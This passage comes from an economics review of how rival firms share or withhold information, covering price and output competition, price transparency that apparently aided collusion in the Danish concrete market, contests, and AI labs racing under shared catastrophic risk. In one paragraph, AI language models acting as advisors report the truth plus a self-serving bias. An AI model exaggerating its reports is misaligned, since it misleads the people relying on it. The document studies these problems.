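Players disclosed weak demand more often when they competed in output and strong demand more often when they competed in prices. When weak demand was very likely, the firm with a 30 per cent chance of learning demand was predicted to switch to revealing only strong demand, but it still revealed weak demand far more often. The players seem to have understood that a rival learns about the market from a disclosure, but not that the rival also learns what they are about to do.

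Players also disclosed more than the theory predicts. In a final round, they had to choose a complete plan before learning anything. In the output games where theory predicts revealing only weak demand, 42 of the 90 players chose that plan and 39 chose to disclose everything. Jansen and Pollak suggest that some people may regard silence as a kind of lying. A company's lawyers and sales staff might be more willing to stay silent, so this result may apply to real firms less well than the difference between output and price competition.

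### Warning a rival about a shared threat

Some information is valuable to a rival because it prevents harm to both firms. If an accident with B's product would cost A $50 million through a backlash against the whole industry, and A's advice would make that accident 10 percentage points less likely, giving the advice is worth $5 million to A. A should share it even if helping B costs A $3 million in lost sales.

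*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) studies firms that share information about computer break-ins and how to prevent them. The American government had encouraged industries to set up centres for this purpose. Shared information can leak. In 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, claiming that CERT had passed on a vulnerability the company had reported.

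In one model, two firms, A and B, sell competing products. They choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. When A shares information, B can protect itself more cheaply and its customers trust it more. A gains indirectly because B, with stronger demand, has less reason to cut its prices.

In the worked case of price competition, both firms start with *a* at 90, and each charges $30 and earns $1,800,000. If A's advice raises B's *a* to 105, B raises its price and A can charge $31. A then earns $1,922,000, even though the advice does not directly increase its own demand. Leaks would reduce this gain by driving away some of A's customers, but A still earns more than it would without advising B as long as they lower its *a* by less than 3.75.

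The closer the products are as substitutes, the more A gains from B's higher prices, so Gal-Or and Ghose find more sharing where competition is stronger. They also find that sharing and investment reinforce each other. Gordon and colleagues, who had earlier looked only at costs, found that firms that receive each other's security information may rely on it and invest less themselves. Which result applies depends largely on whether customers notice the sharing and reward it. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, neither firm shares if sharing frightens customers away from both.

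In the model, a firm chooses how much information to share, but it can't choose to share good results and withhold bad ones. The model therefore explains why A might warn B about a flaw in a component they both use, but it can't be used to predict whether A would reveal that its own product scored 12.

### How shared data can help firms collude

In the models so far, firms keep competing after they exchange information. Firms that want to keep prices high together can instead use the information to catch anyone who cheats.

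In a simple example, firms A and B each earn $10 million a month while both keep their prices high. A firm that secretly gives discounts earns $18 million a month until its rival finds out, after which both earn $6 million a month. Over a year, keeping prices high earns a firm $120 million. Secret discounts earn it $180 million if they stay hidden for nine months, but only $84 million if the rival finds out after one month. Discounting is more profitable only if it stays hidden for more than four months, so anything that exposes discounts sooner makes high prices easier to maintain, even if the firms never discuss prices.

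Disclosure seems to have raised prices in the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete. Manufacturers published list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts, typically more than a quarter off. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete, using invoices from 18 plants in three regions. It hoped builders would shop around and force prices down. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that the average price of the two grades instead rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 per cent.

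The details fit the theory of collusion well. Concrete sets within hours, so a builder can usually choose between fewer than five plants, and each plant has only a few rivals to watch. The authority published its first figures in April 1994 and its second in early July. Around Aarhus, prices rose by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July and then levelled off. Prices at the four plants there had differed from their average by up to 30 per cent, but by the end they differed by only about 2 to 4 per cent, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

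Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations. Building work was recovering from a recession, and concrete production in 1994 was almost 20 per cent higher than the year before. But production was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987 they had made over 50 per cent more concrete than in 1994 while using only about 41 per cent of their production capacity and 62 per cent of their delivery capacity. Costs had not risen much either. Wages and energy prices had barely changed, and cement, the main ingredient, had become cheaper.

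The regional differences also suggest that publication caused the increase. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly the whole local market. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

The study lacks a proper comparison. The authority would not release its earlier price data, and Albaek and colleagues had no data on each firm's costs or on regions where the authority published nothing. An unusual local change in 1994 could therefore account for some of the increase, though it would have to explain both the timing and the disappearance of the discounts. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996, after noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

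The concrete makers could not easily have set up such a system themselves. A firm that gives secret discounts has a strong incentive to leave them out of its reports to a trade association, and the authority would probably have objected to the exchange. The authority collected the invoices itself, so the firms received figures about each other that they could trust.

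## Disclosing one's position in a race

Some firms compete for a single prize, such as a patent or the lead in a new market. In the models of output and price competition, B always adjusts in the same direction when A raises its output or price. In a race, B may be discouraged if A has a large lead but try harder if the lead is narrow, so disclosure can weaken or intensify competition. A may not know which to expect, because it doesn't know B's position either.

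### Sharing information before a contest

Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information Sharing in Contests*, study a race in which the firm that spends more always wins and neither firm gets its money back. Each firm privately knows how much winning is worth to it. The results also apply if each firm instead privately knows its cost of competing, which is closer to knowing its position.

Suppose first that each firm knows what winning is worth to the other. Both vary their spending at random, because a rival could beat a predictable amount by spending slightly more. If winning is worth $100 million to A and $20 million to B, B stays out 80 per cent of the time, and the two firms together spend $12 million on average. If winning is worth $95 million to B instead, B stays out 5 per cent of the time, and their average combined spending rises to about $93 million.

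Now suppose that each firm knows only its own value, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100 million. If neither discloses, a firm that values winning at $100 million spends $50 million, and one that values it at $60 million spends $18 million. If A alone proves that its value is $100 million, a rival with a value below about $37 million gives up, and one with a value of $40 million spends $3 million instead of $8 million. But a rival with a value of $60 million spends $23 million instead of $18 million, and one with a value of $100 million spends $63 million instead of $50 million. A's expected profit falls from $50 million to about $37 million, because disclosure discourages the rivals that were easy to beat and leads the others to spend more.

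A firm with a lower value also loses by disclosing, whether or not its rival discloses. If firm B has revealed its value and firm A has not, A can stay out when its own value is lower and otherwise spend just enough to be sure of winning. This earns A as much as it would get if both values were known, and staying silent sometimes lets it do better.

A quid pro quo agreement, by contrast, leaves each firm's average profit in this example unchanged at $16.7 million. Sharing reduces each firm's average spending from $16.7 million to $13.9 million, but it also means that the firm that values winning less sometimes wins, and the resulting loss exactly cancels the saving. The firms might therefore agree to share, and Kovenock and colleagues find that firms that dislike risk would often strictly prefer to.

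So far the firms' values have been independent, or private. With a common value, the prize is worth the same to both firms, but each knows only part of what determines that worth. Suppose that each firm has an estimate between $0 and $100 million and that the prize is worth the average of the two. If both firms share, they agree on the value and compete until their combined spending equals it on average, so each spends $25 million and makes no profit. If neither shares, each spends an average of $16.7 million and makes $8.3 million, so the firms will never agree to share.

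Sharing thus reduces effort when values are private and increases it when they are common. If the effort is useful research, the public may gain from banning sharing when values are private and requiring it when they are common. If the effort is dangerous, the public may gain from the opposite policies.

These results assume that firms decide ex ante whether to share. Waiting until the interim stage does not make disclosure more attractive. Even a firm that has learned that winning is worth $100 million does better by staying silent if its rival stays silent. Silence therefore does not unravel, because no firm gains by being the first to disclose. In another equilibrium, both firms disclose because each would respond to silence by spending aggressively, but a firm neither gains nor loses by disclosing.

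This model excludes luck, and neither firm can observe the other during the contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) cites evidence from Lemus and Marshall on prediction contests in which entrants could see some of what others were doing. More information reduced participation but improved the best results, as one would expect if weaker entrants gave up and stronger ones tried harder.

### When haste endangers everyone

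*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds the possibility that the winner causes a disaster. The paper is about states developing military technology, but its model also fits two firms.

Each side has a capability and can give up some performance to make its technology safer. In an example with firms A and B, each firm's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 points, and a firm can give up as many as 100 points for safety. If the winner has given up 70 points, its technology has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. In the full model, a loser may still benefit from a rival's safe success, and "enmity" is how much worse losing is than winning. The example assumes the highest enmity, so a loser gets nothing.

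The firm with the higher performance is more likely to win. Decisiveness, written m, is how strongly a small lead raises that chance. If k is performance in hundreds of points,

probability that A wins = e^(m × k of A) / (e^(m × k of A) + e^(m × k of B)).

A lead of 10 points gives a firm a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and 99 per cent when it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once the remaining steps are clear.

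The choices are simplest when decisiveness is unlimited and the better performer always wins:

| What each firm knows | Points given up for safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm's capability, not even its own | 100 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The leader gives up as many points as its lead, up to 100 | 42% |

Suppose A's capability is 160. If A doesn't know B's capability, it gives up 80 points to take precautions, and the chance of disaster if it wins is 20 per cent. If A learns that B's capability is only 20, it can give up the full 100 points and stay ahead, and the chance falls to zero. If A learns that B's capability is 150, it gives up only 10 points, because B could otherwise overtake it by taking no precautions, and the chance rises to 90 per cent.

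In this example the second effect is stronger on average, so publishing capabilities increases the danger. It also makes the firms worse off. Before learning its capability, each firm expects a 33 per cent chance of winning safely if capabilities stay private, but only 29 per cent if they are made public. The race is safest when firms have no idea where they stand, because each then expects a few points of performance to make little difference.

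When decisiveness is lower, close rivals have less reason to take risks. Two firms that know they are level each give up 20 points when decisiveness is 10, 50 points when it is 4, and all 100 points when it is 2. A weak firm that doesn't know its rival's capability must allow for the possibility that it is behind. Suppose capability is equally likely to be 0 or 100. At a decisiveness of 4, the chance of disaster is 32 per cent if capabilities are public and 21 per cent if they are private. At a decisiveness of 2, it is 3.9 per cent if public and 4.5 per cent if private. This is because two weak firms that know they are level take no risks, whereas a weak firm that is unsure gives up only 86 points.

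Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same reversal. With the values they plot, public information is less risky than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6. An earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues found public information more dangerous when enmity was high, but it assumed that the better performer always won. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that states are never safer knowing only their own capability than knowing neither their own nor their rival's.

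The danger increases if the loser's product can also cause a disaster. Suppose neither firm knows its own capability or its rival's, and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. Each firm then gives up 50 points instead of 100, because half the benefit of its caution would go to its rival if the rival won. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States was not far behind. It gave new priority to its delayed satellite programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six weapons without provoking its rivals into a race. The model can describe real events like these, but the cases are too few, and too different in other ways, to test it.

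### Restraint that depends on watching the rival

In these models each side chooses its effort or safety once, so it cannot respond if its rival speeds up later. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge also advances, but more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment.

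Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under the racing profile, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to pause to let it do so. Once the firms are level, they develop together at the same pace as safety knowledge advances. They stop waiting for safety knowledge only if it has fallen too far behind.

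Suppose a firm's full-speed development raises its own profits at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 per cent a year, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can. Profits then grow at 10 per cent a year if both firms race and 5 per cent if both pace. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is 6 per cent a year whenever the leader is ahead of safety knowledge. If the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, racing is worth 9.1 times a firm's current annual profit, and pacing from the safety threshold is worth 10 times.

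Pacing and racing are both equilibria. If A speeds up while B is pacing, B sees this and keeps up, so A gains no lead and ends up with 9.1 instead of 10. If B will race regardless, A gains nothing by slowing down. Until B caught up, a leader that slowed to the rate at which safety knowledge grows would avoid the 6 per cent risk, but its profits would grow 10 percentage points a year more slowly.

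The outcome therefore depends on the risk:

- Below 5 per cent a year, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because the extra growth is worth more than the danger.
- From 5 to 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and above 5 per cent both firms prefer pacing.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the risk grows as the leader gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would give racing the same value. Pacing becomes more attractive when safety progresses faster or firms are more patient.

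This restraint works only if a firm can see that its rival is keeping to the agreed speed. AI firms use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before a rival can see new capability. During the lag, A can race while B continues to pace. With the numbers above and a lag of one year, secretly racing is worth 9.5 times A's current profit, less than the 10 times it gets by pacing. With a lag of three years, racing is worth 10.3 times, because A has built a lead equal to 18 months of full-speed work by the time B responds. Pacing can't be sustained once the lag exceeds about 2.1 years.

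Shortening the lag matters only when the risk is between 5 and 10 per cent a year. Below that range, the firms cannot sustain pacing however short the lag, and at 10 per cent or more they can sustain it with any lag. Racing remains a possible outcome at every lag, so seeing each other's progress sooner can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could help by working inside the firms and tracking their progress before release.

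The model assumes that hidden capability is neither profitable nor dangerous until release. Secret racing is less attractive than these figures suggest if a firm can cause a disaster while using a model internally, and more attractive if the firm can profit from internal use, for instance by speeding up its own research.

### Why faster detection can backfire

Even if A can see whether B has stopped, it may doubt that B ever will. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem in a model where a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and it suspects that its rival may be a type that would never stop.

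If each firm were certain that its rival was rational, faster detection would only help. Both firms always stop racing if the detection delay is short enough, but they might race forever if it is too long, because a firm that stopped would lose too much ground before its rival noticed and stopped too.

This changes when each firm doubts that its rival is rational. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and disaster comes after an average of one year of racing, if we read their rates as annual. The table shows what four plans are worth to a firm, as multiples of its current annual profit. In the first two columns, a rational rival stops immediately. In the last two, it races until it sees the other firm stop.

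| Average delay in detecting a stop | Stop immediately | Race until the rival's stop is visible | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years 4 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped racing would take years to arrive, two rational firms can both stop immediately, because each prefers stopping without proof to years of unnecessary danger. They may also both race forever, because neither would stop first if it expected the other to keep going.

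When the average delay is one year, each firm loses little enough by waiting that it would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so the two can no longer stop together. But a firm that stopped first would still lose too much before a rational rival followed. Both firms therefore race until disaster in every equilibrium.

When the detection delay is only four months, a rational rival follows quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Early stopping is then possible again, with one firm stopping first and the other following once it sees the stop. In this example, firms no longer stop simultaneously when the average delay falls below about 28 months, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when it falls below about seven months.

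The recovery is incomplete. Under Fudenberg and Koh's results, the chance that two rational firms still race forever could be as high as 66 per cent if detection takes four months, and 30 per cent if it is instant. Both limits fall with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so more trust would reduce them.

### Publishing every finding

A firm can give up its lead entirely by publishing the know-how behind it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines an extreme case in which every AI developer publishes all its capability findings at once.

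Gan models the period after AI can automate machine learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster research leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake.

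When the three labs race, they put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, that share would be 0.06 per cent, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent.

A racing lab has two reasons to go faster than the common rule would allow. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and each month it saves improves its chance of winning the prize. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require.

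Immediate publication removes both reasons to speed up. Since every lab can use every finding, no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also moves all three forward together, so a lab that speeds up faces all the added danger. Gan concludes that the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, even if each still chose its own research share.

The 18-month full-speed period and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that safety research receives a fixed 5 per cent of it, that the prize makes up half the industry's final value, and that the danger ends when the period does. Under these assumptions,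 the common rule extends the period to 69 months. If the full-speed period is 36 months instead, the rule extends it to 84. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. For full-speed periods shorter than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the assumed racing behaviour.

Gan's result might not hold if labs don't publish everything promptly. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until then, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. This may reconcile Gan's conclusion with Bostrom's concern that openness could make a race dangerously close, since partial publication can bring rivals level but still let one of them pull ahead. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, which could read anything the labs published.

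The labs also have to be willing to publish. On Gan's figures, if all three published, the expected value of each lab's stake would be about 3.3 times what it would be if all three raced, because the better chance of survival far outweighs the loss from the delay. But a lab that used the other two labs' findings and kept its own secret could get ahead of both. A leader might be more willing to sell its know-how to a lagging rival than to give it away.

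Gan distinguishes publishing capability findings from monitoring safety work. Monitoring leaves each lab's head start intact. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

### What a firm can see, and when it can respond

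These models give different advice on transparency partly because they make different things visible:

| Source | What a firm may learn about its rival | How it can respond | Effect of more openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Information Sharing in Contests* | How much winning is worth to it | Choose its effort once | Less effort with private values, more with common values |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Its capability at the start | Choose its level of safety once | More danger when decisiveness is high, otherwise often less |
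| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Its progress so far | Change speed at any time | Restraint becomes easier to sustain |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether it has stopped | Stop permanently | Can first prevent early stopping and then restore it |
| Gan | All its capability findings | Use them immediately | Racing slows to the coordinated pace |

Suppose firm A scores 151 and firm B scores 150 on a joint test of capability. If each firm has one decision left before launch, both learn from the result that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. If they will repeat the test every month and can slow down or speed up in between, each can use the same result to check that the other has not raced ahead. A single test at the end of development is therefore more like the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and regular testing throughout is more like *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

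Regular testing may still not be enough if the firms distrust each other's intentions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm knows how its rival will respond to what it sees, so earlier information only makes cheating less profitable. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm doesn't know whether its rival would ever stop, and earlier information also reduces what it loses by waiting for the rival to stop first. Whether faster monitoring helps two real firms would depend on how long detection takes now and how much they trust each other, and nobody has measured either well enough to apply the model's thresholds.

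The models of dangerous races also assume that both sides already know how great the danger is. In practice, one firm may know more than its rival, and its warning could slow the race if the rival believed it.

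## When a rival cannot check the claim

Suppose firm A finds a danger in a component that its rival, firm B, also uses, and B cannot repeat the test before it launches. B then has only A's word about the danger, and has a reason to doubt it because A gains if B launches late.

### How much of a warning B can believe

Suppose the danger has a severity from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only A knows the severity. B wants to delay its launch by one day for each point of severity, while A wants B to wait 12 days longer than that. We assume each firm's loss grows with the square of the difference between B's actual delay and the delay that firm wants.

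B can't assume A's figure is accurate, because A would report 52 when the severity was 40. If B subtracted 12 from every figure, A would add 24 instead, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in any equilibrium A in effect reports only which of several ranges the severity lies in.

In this example, A can report one of two ranges. If A says the severity is below 26, B waits 13 days. If A says it is above 26, B waits 63 days. When the severity is exactly 26, A wants 38 days, which is equally far from 13 and 63. When it is 20, A wants 32 days, so it prefers 13 to 63. When it is 30, A wants 42 days, so it prefers 63. A therefore has no reason to lie about the range, although it would lie about the exact figure.

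Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the general rule for this case. If A wants B to wait b days too long, each range is 4b points wider than the one below it. With N ranges, the width of the lowest is

100/N − 2b(N − 1),

and N can be any number that keeps this positive. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of b, and how far B's delay then is from the right one on average.

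| Extra days A wants | Most ranges possible | Where they divide | B's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A reports the exact figure | | 0 days |
| 1 | 7 | 2, 9, 19, 33, 51, 74 | 4.7 days |
| 4 | 4 | 1, 18, 51 | 9.5 days |
| 12 | 2 | 26 | 15.4 days |
| 25 or more | 1 | | 25 days |

The ranges widen towards the top because A is tempted to exaggerate, so B learns more from a reassurance than from an alarm. Even if A wants only four extra days, it cannot credibly tell B whether the severity is 55 or 95. This hurts A as well. If A could bind itself to telling the truth, B would always be 12 days short of what A wants, but A would no longer also suffer from B's guesswork. An equilibrium in which B ignores everything A says also always exists.

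In laboratory tests, people reveal less as their interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but often more than it allows. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the same in eight AI language models placed in A's position. The models mostly reported the truth plus the bias, like a firm that always says 52 when the true figure is 40. The receiver was a statistical procedure that had learned from the models' messages how they exaggerated, so it could correct for it. B might be able to do this with a rival that reports every month, but not with one that sends a single warning.

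### When every firm would tell the same lie

A can convey some information about the danger because the more severe it is, the longer A wants B to delay. When firms compete in output, a firm wants its rival to believe the same thing whatever the truth is, so the rival learns nothing from a claim it cannot check.

Ziv (1993), subtitled *The Truth-Telling Problem*, examined claims that a rival cannot check. In the earlier example of output competition, B produces half as much if it believes A's unit cost is $0 as it does if it believes the cost is $60. If A's cost is $60, A earns $100,000 by admitting this and $400,000 if B believes the cost is $0. A will therefore claim a cost of $0 whichever cost it has, and B learns nothing from the claim.

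The finding that such firms gain by committing to share their costs assumed that rivals could check the figures. As Goltsman and Pavlov report, Ziv pointed out that a firm's costs are recorded in internal accounts that no outsider audits, and that a contract punishing a firm for misleading its rival might break antitrust law. Goltsman and Pavlov extend the result to more general costs and demand. They also prove that exchanging messages for any fixed number of rounds doesn't help, unless some firms have costs so high that they would never produce.

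Ziv proposes attaching a payment to the claim. Suppose B believes that A's cost is low only if A publicly destroys $300,000. A high-cost firm would gain exactly $300,000 by being believed, so it has no reason to pay. A low-cost firm would gain $900,000, because it earns $2,500,000 if B believes it and $1,600,000 if B thinks its cost is high, so it pays. If the two costs are equally likely, A earns $1,150,000 on average after any payment, slightly more than the $1,125,000 it earns when B knows nothing.

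The payment isn't always worth making. If A's cost is low 80 per cent of the time, B already expects a strong competitor and holds back. A would then earn $1,780,000 on average with the payments and $1,908,000 without communication. Ziv also finds that signalling sometimes costs more than the benefit it brings.

Firms can reduce this cost by paying each other instead of destroying the money. A's incentives are the same whether the $300,000 is destroyed or paid to B. If both firms have private costs and make such payments, each receives on average as much as it pays. Such an arrangement could be hard to explain to a competition authority, which would see two rivals exchanging cost data and cash.

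### Signals that cost some firms more than others

Kartik points out in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that destroying money costs every firm the same. It works as a signal in Ziv's case because a low-cost firm gains $900,000 from being believed to have low costs, while a high-cost firm gains only $300,000. If both gained the same amount, a high-cost firm would be willing to destroy just as much money as a low-cost one.

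Other signals work because they cost less for a firm with good news. Suppose firm A would earn an extra $10 million in profit by promising to pay $40 million after any accident. If A's product is safe, with a 5 per cent chance of an accident, the promise costs $2 million on average. If the product is dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance, the promise costs $20 million on average, so A won't make it.

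Arrow's information paradox makes it harder for a firm to prove that it has valuable know-how. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983, *Innovation and Communication*) studied research rivals that want to demonstrate their private knowledge but can do so only in ways that also help their competitors. In an earlier version, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1980), the firm with private knowledge sells new shares to pay for an investment.

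Suppose firm A needs $20 million from investors to compete for a $100 million prize. Its chance of winning is 60 per cent if it is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak. A could publish a preliminary finding that rivals would use. Doing so would cut its chance only to 50 per cent if it is strong, because a strong firm has more in reserve, but to 10 per cent if it is weak.

If investors take publication as a sign of strength, they will accept 40 per cent of the prize in return for their money. A strong firm that publishes then keeps $30 million on average. If it stays silent, investors take it for a weak firm and demand two thirds of the prize, which leaves it $20 million. A weak firm would keep $6 million by publishing and $10 million by staying silent, so only strong firms publish and investors are right to trust the signal. A strong firm would have kept $40 million if it could have convinced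 investors without informing its rivals, so informing them costs it $10 million.

A firm sometimes intends its disclosure for its rival. In *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information*, Anton and Yao consider an innovator whose patent a court may later strike down. The innovator may gain by disclosing information that its rival can use, because the disclosure signals that the innovator's capability is strong.

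### Speaking to two audiences at once

A public statement by A reaches investors, customers and B at the same time. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines how this changes what each audience can believe.

Suppose firm A's product is either strong or weak. A wants its bank to know which, because a loan of the wrong size would cost it $4 million. A always wants its rival B to think the product is strong, so that B stays out of the market. When the product is weak, keeping B out is worth $3 million to A. If A talks to each of them privately, the bank can believe what A says, but B can't. If A makes a single public claim that both hear, lying about a weak product would gain it $3 million but lose it $4 million on the loan, so A tells the truth and B can believe it too. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

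If keeping B out were worth $9 million, A would lie in public about a weak product, and the bank could no longer believe its public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. A would have to speak to the bank in private to be believed.

A firm may even be credible in public when neither audience would believe it in private. Suppose A has studied a new market and wants investors to think the market is rich but B to think it is poor and stay away. If the market is rich, saying so publicly brings A $10 million from investors and costs it $6 million when B enters. If the market is poor, falsely calling it rich would bring only $3 million from investors and would cost $5 million by attracting B. A does best to tell the truth in both cases, because any lie that would help it with one audience would hurt it more with the other.

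The speaker may still prefer to stay vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a manager with two candidates for one promotion. Each candidate would leave if she learned that the other would get it. If each thinks her own chances are good enough, the manager keeps both by saying nothing.

Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) studied a similar effect with costly signals, where a firm signals to the capital market and a rival at the same time. Bhattacharya and Ritter's firm also has these two audiences, but the rival's presence makes its signal costly, not less believable. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence that adding a second audience changed how the sender communicated with the first.

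### Warnings from a competitor

If a false warning costs A nothing and B's delay is worth $10 million to A, then A will warn B whether or not the component is dangerous, and B should ignore the warning. The warning is more believable if A also stops using the component. Suppose stopping costs A $15 million in sales but saves it $20 million in accidents if the danger is real. Including the $10 million from B's delay, A gains $15 million by warning B and stopping if the danger is real, but loses $5 million if A invented it.

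The same step would be much less convincing from a firm with little to sell. If stopping cost A only $4 million, A would gain $6 million from a false alarm. A public warning can have the same effect as stopping, because customers who hear that the shared component is dangerous may leave A too. A private warning about B's product alone costs A nothing and deserves the most suspicion.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this problem between two competing AI labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting risks early, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab. The paper argues that a race can make warnings look manipulative, and that evidence of an imminent danger won't lead to joint action if rivals suspect the risk is exaggerated.

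The labs in the model also fall into what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is a delayed response to changed conditions). Because they fear losing their position in the race, they act only when risk is very high, and even compelling warnings do not lead them to coordinate on safety work.

A simple calculation, separate from the paper's own model, shows how fear of falling behind can raise the threshold for acting. Suppose a safety project costs a lab $20 million and removes a danger that would cost it $100 million. Outside a race, the lab would act if the chance of disaster were above 20 per cent. Now suppose a lab that stops for the project while its rival carries on loses $40 million to that rival. Each lab will then act only if the chance is above 60 per cent, whatever the other does. If both know that the chance is 50 per cent, neither acts, so B may carry on even if it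 fully believes A's warning. Each lab then expects to lose $50 million, although each would lose only $20 million if both did the project.

There is some evidence that people respond to their position in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' unsafe choices depended on what their opponent had done and on whether they were ahead or behind. After accounting for these two factors, participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict those choices. The game was simplified, and a lab's board may be more careful than a player in an experiment, but the board also has more to lose by falling behind.

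Even a real accident might not slow a race between rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes the players think the danger is greater, but the pressure to finish first remains, and in some cases the race speeds up. This could happen if each player trusts itself more than its rival to avoid the next disaster. The paper concludes that an accident will slow the race only if it changes what the players stand to gain or lose, for example through new liability rules.

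The other main result in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing results selectively to make a warning seem more severe. A firm that wants to alarm a rival hides reassuring tests, much as a firm promoting a product hides failed ones. Suppose firm B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of danger, and that each test sounds an alarm 60 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 20 per cent if it isn't. If its rival A ran three tests and all gave alarms, B should raise its estimate to 87 per cent. If B believes that A ran ten tests and would show three alarms whenever it had that many, the same evidence should raise it to only 43 per cent. This suspicion also makes warnings less convincing when they come from an honest firm that ran only three tests.

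The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to verifying the evidence, probably partly because a lie would soon be exposed. If a false warning gains A $10 million when B believes it but costs A $30 million when B exposes it, lying no longer pays once the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. But a rival this close would probably have found the danger soon anyway, and the rivals that most need a warning are the least able to check it. A warning to a rival that is close can still be valuable if it arrives a month before a launch.

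Sharing more of the evidence would help B check A's claim, but the evidence may include A's know-how. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers report test results, accidents, near misses and safeguards to governments and to each other, but share details of how they train their models only with governments. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of information overlap. This division protects A's commercial secrets, but B may need the training details to tell whether its own model has the same danger as A's.

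### When a warning triggers a joint pause

A warning could instead require both firms to stop. This would address the fear of falling behind, which restraint by only one firm does not. In Gan's model of racing labs, one lab holding back does not slow the others, because they still gain just as much from speeding up.

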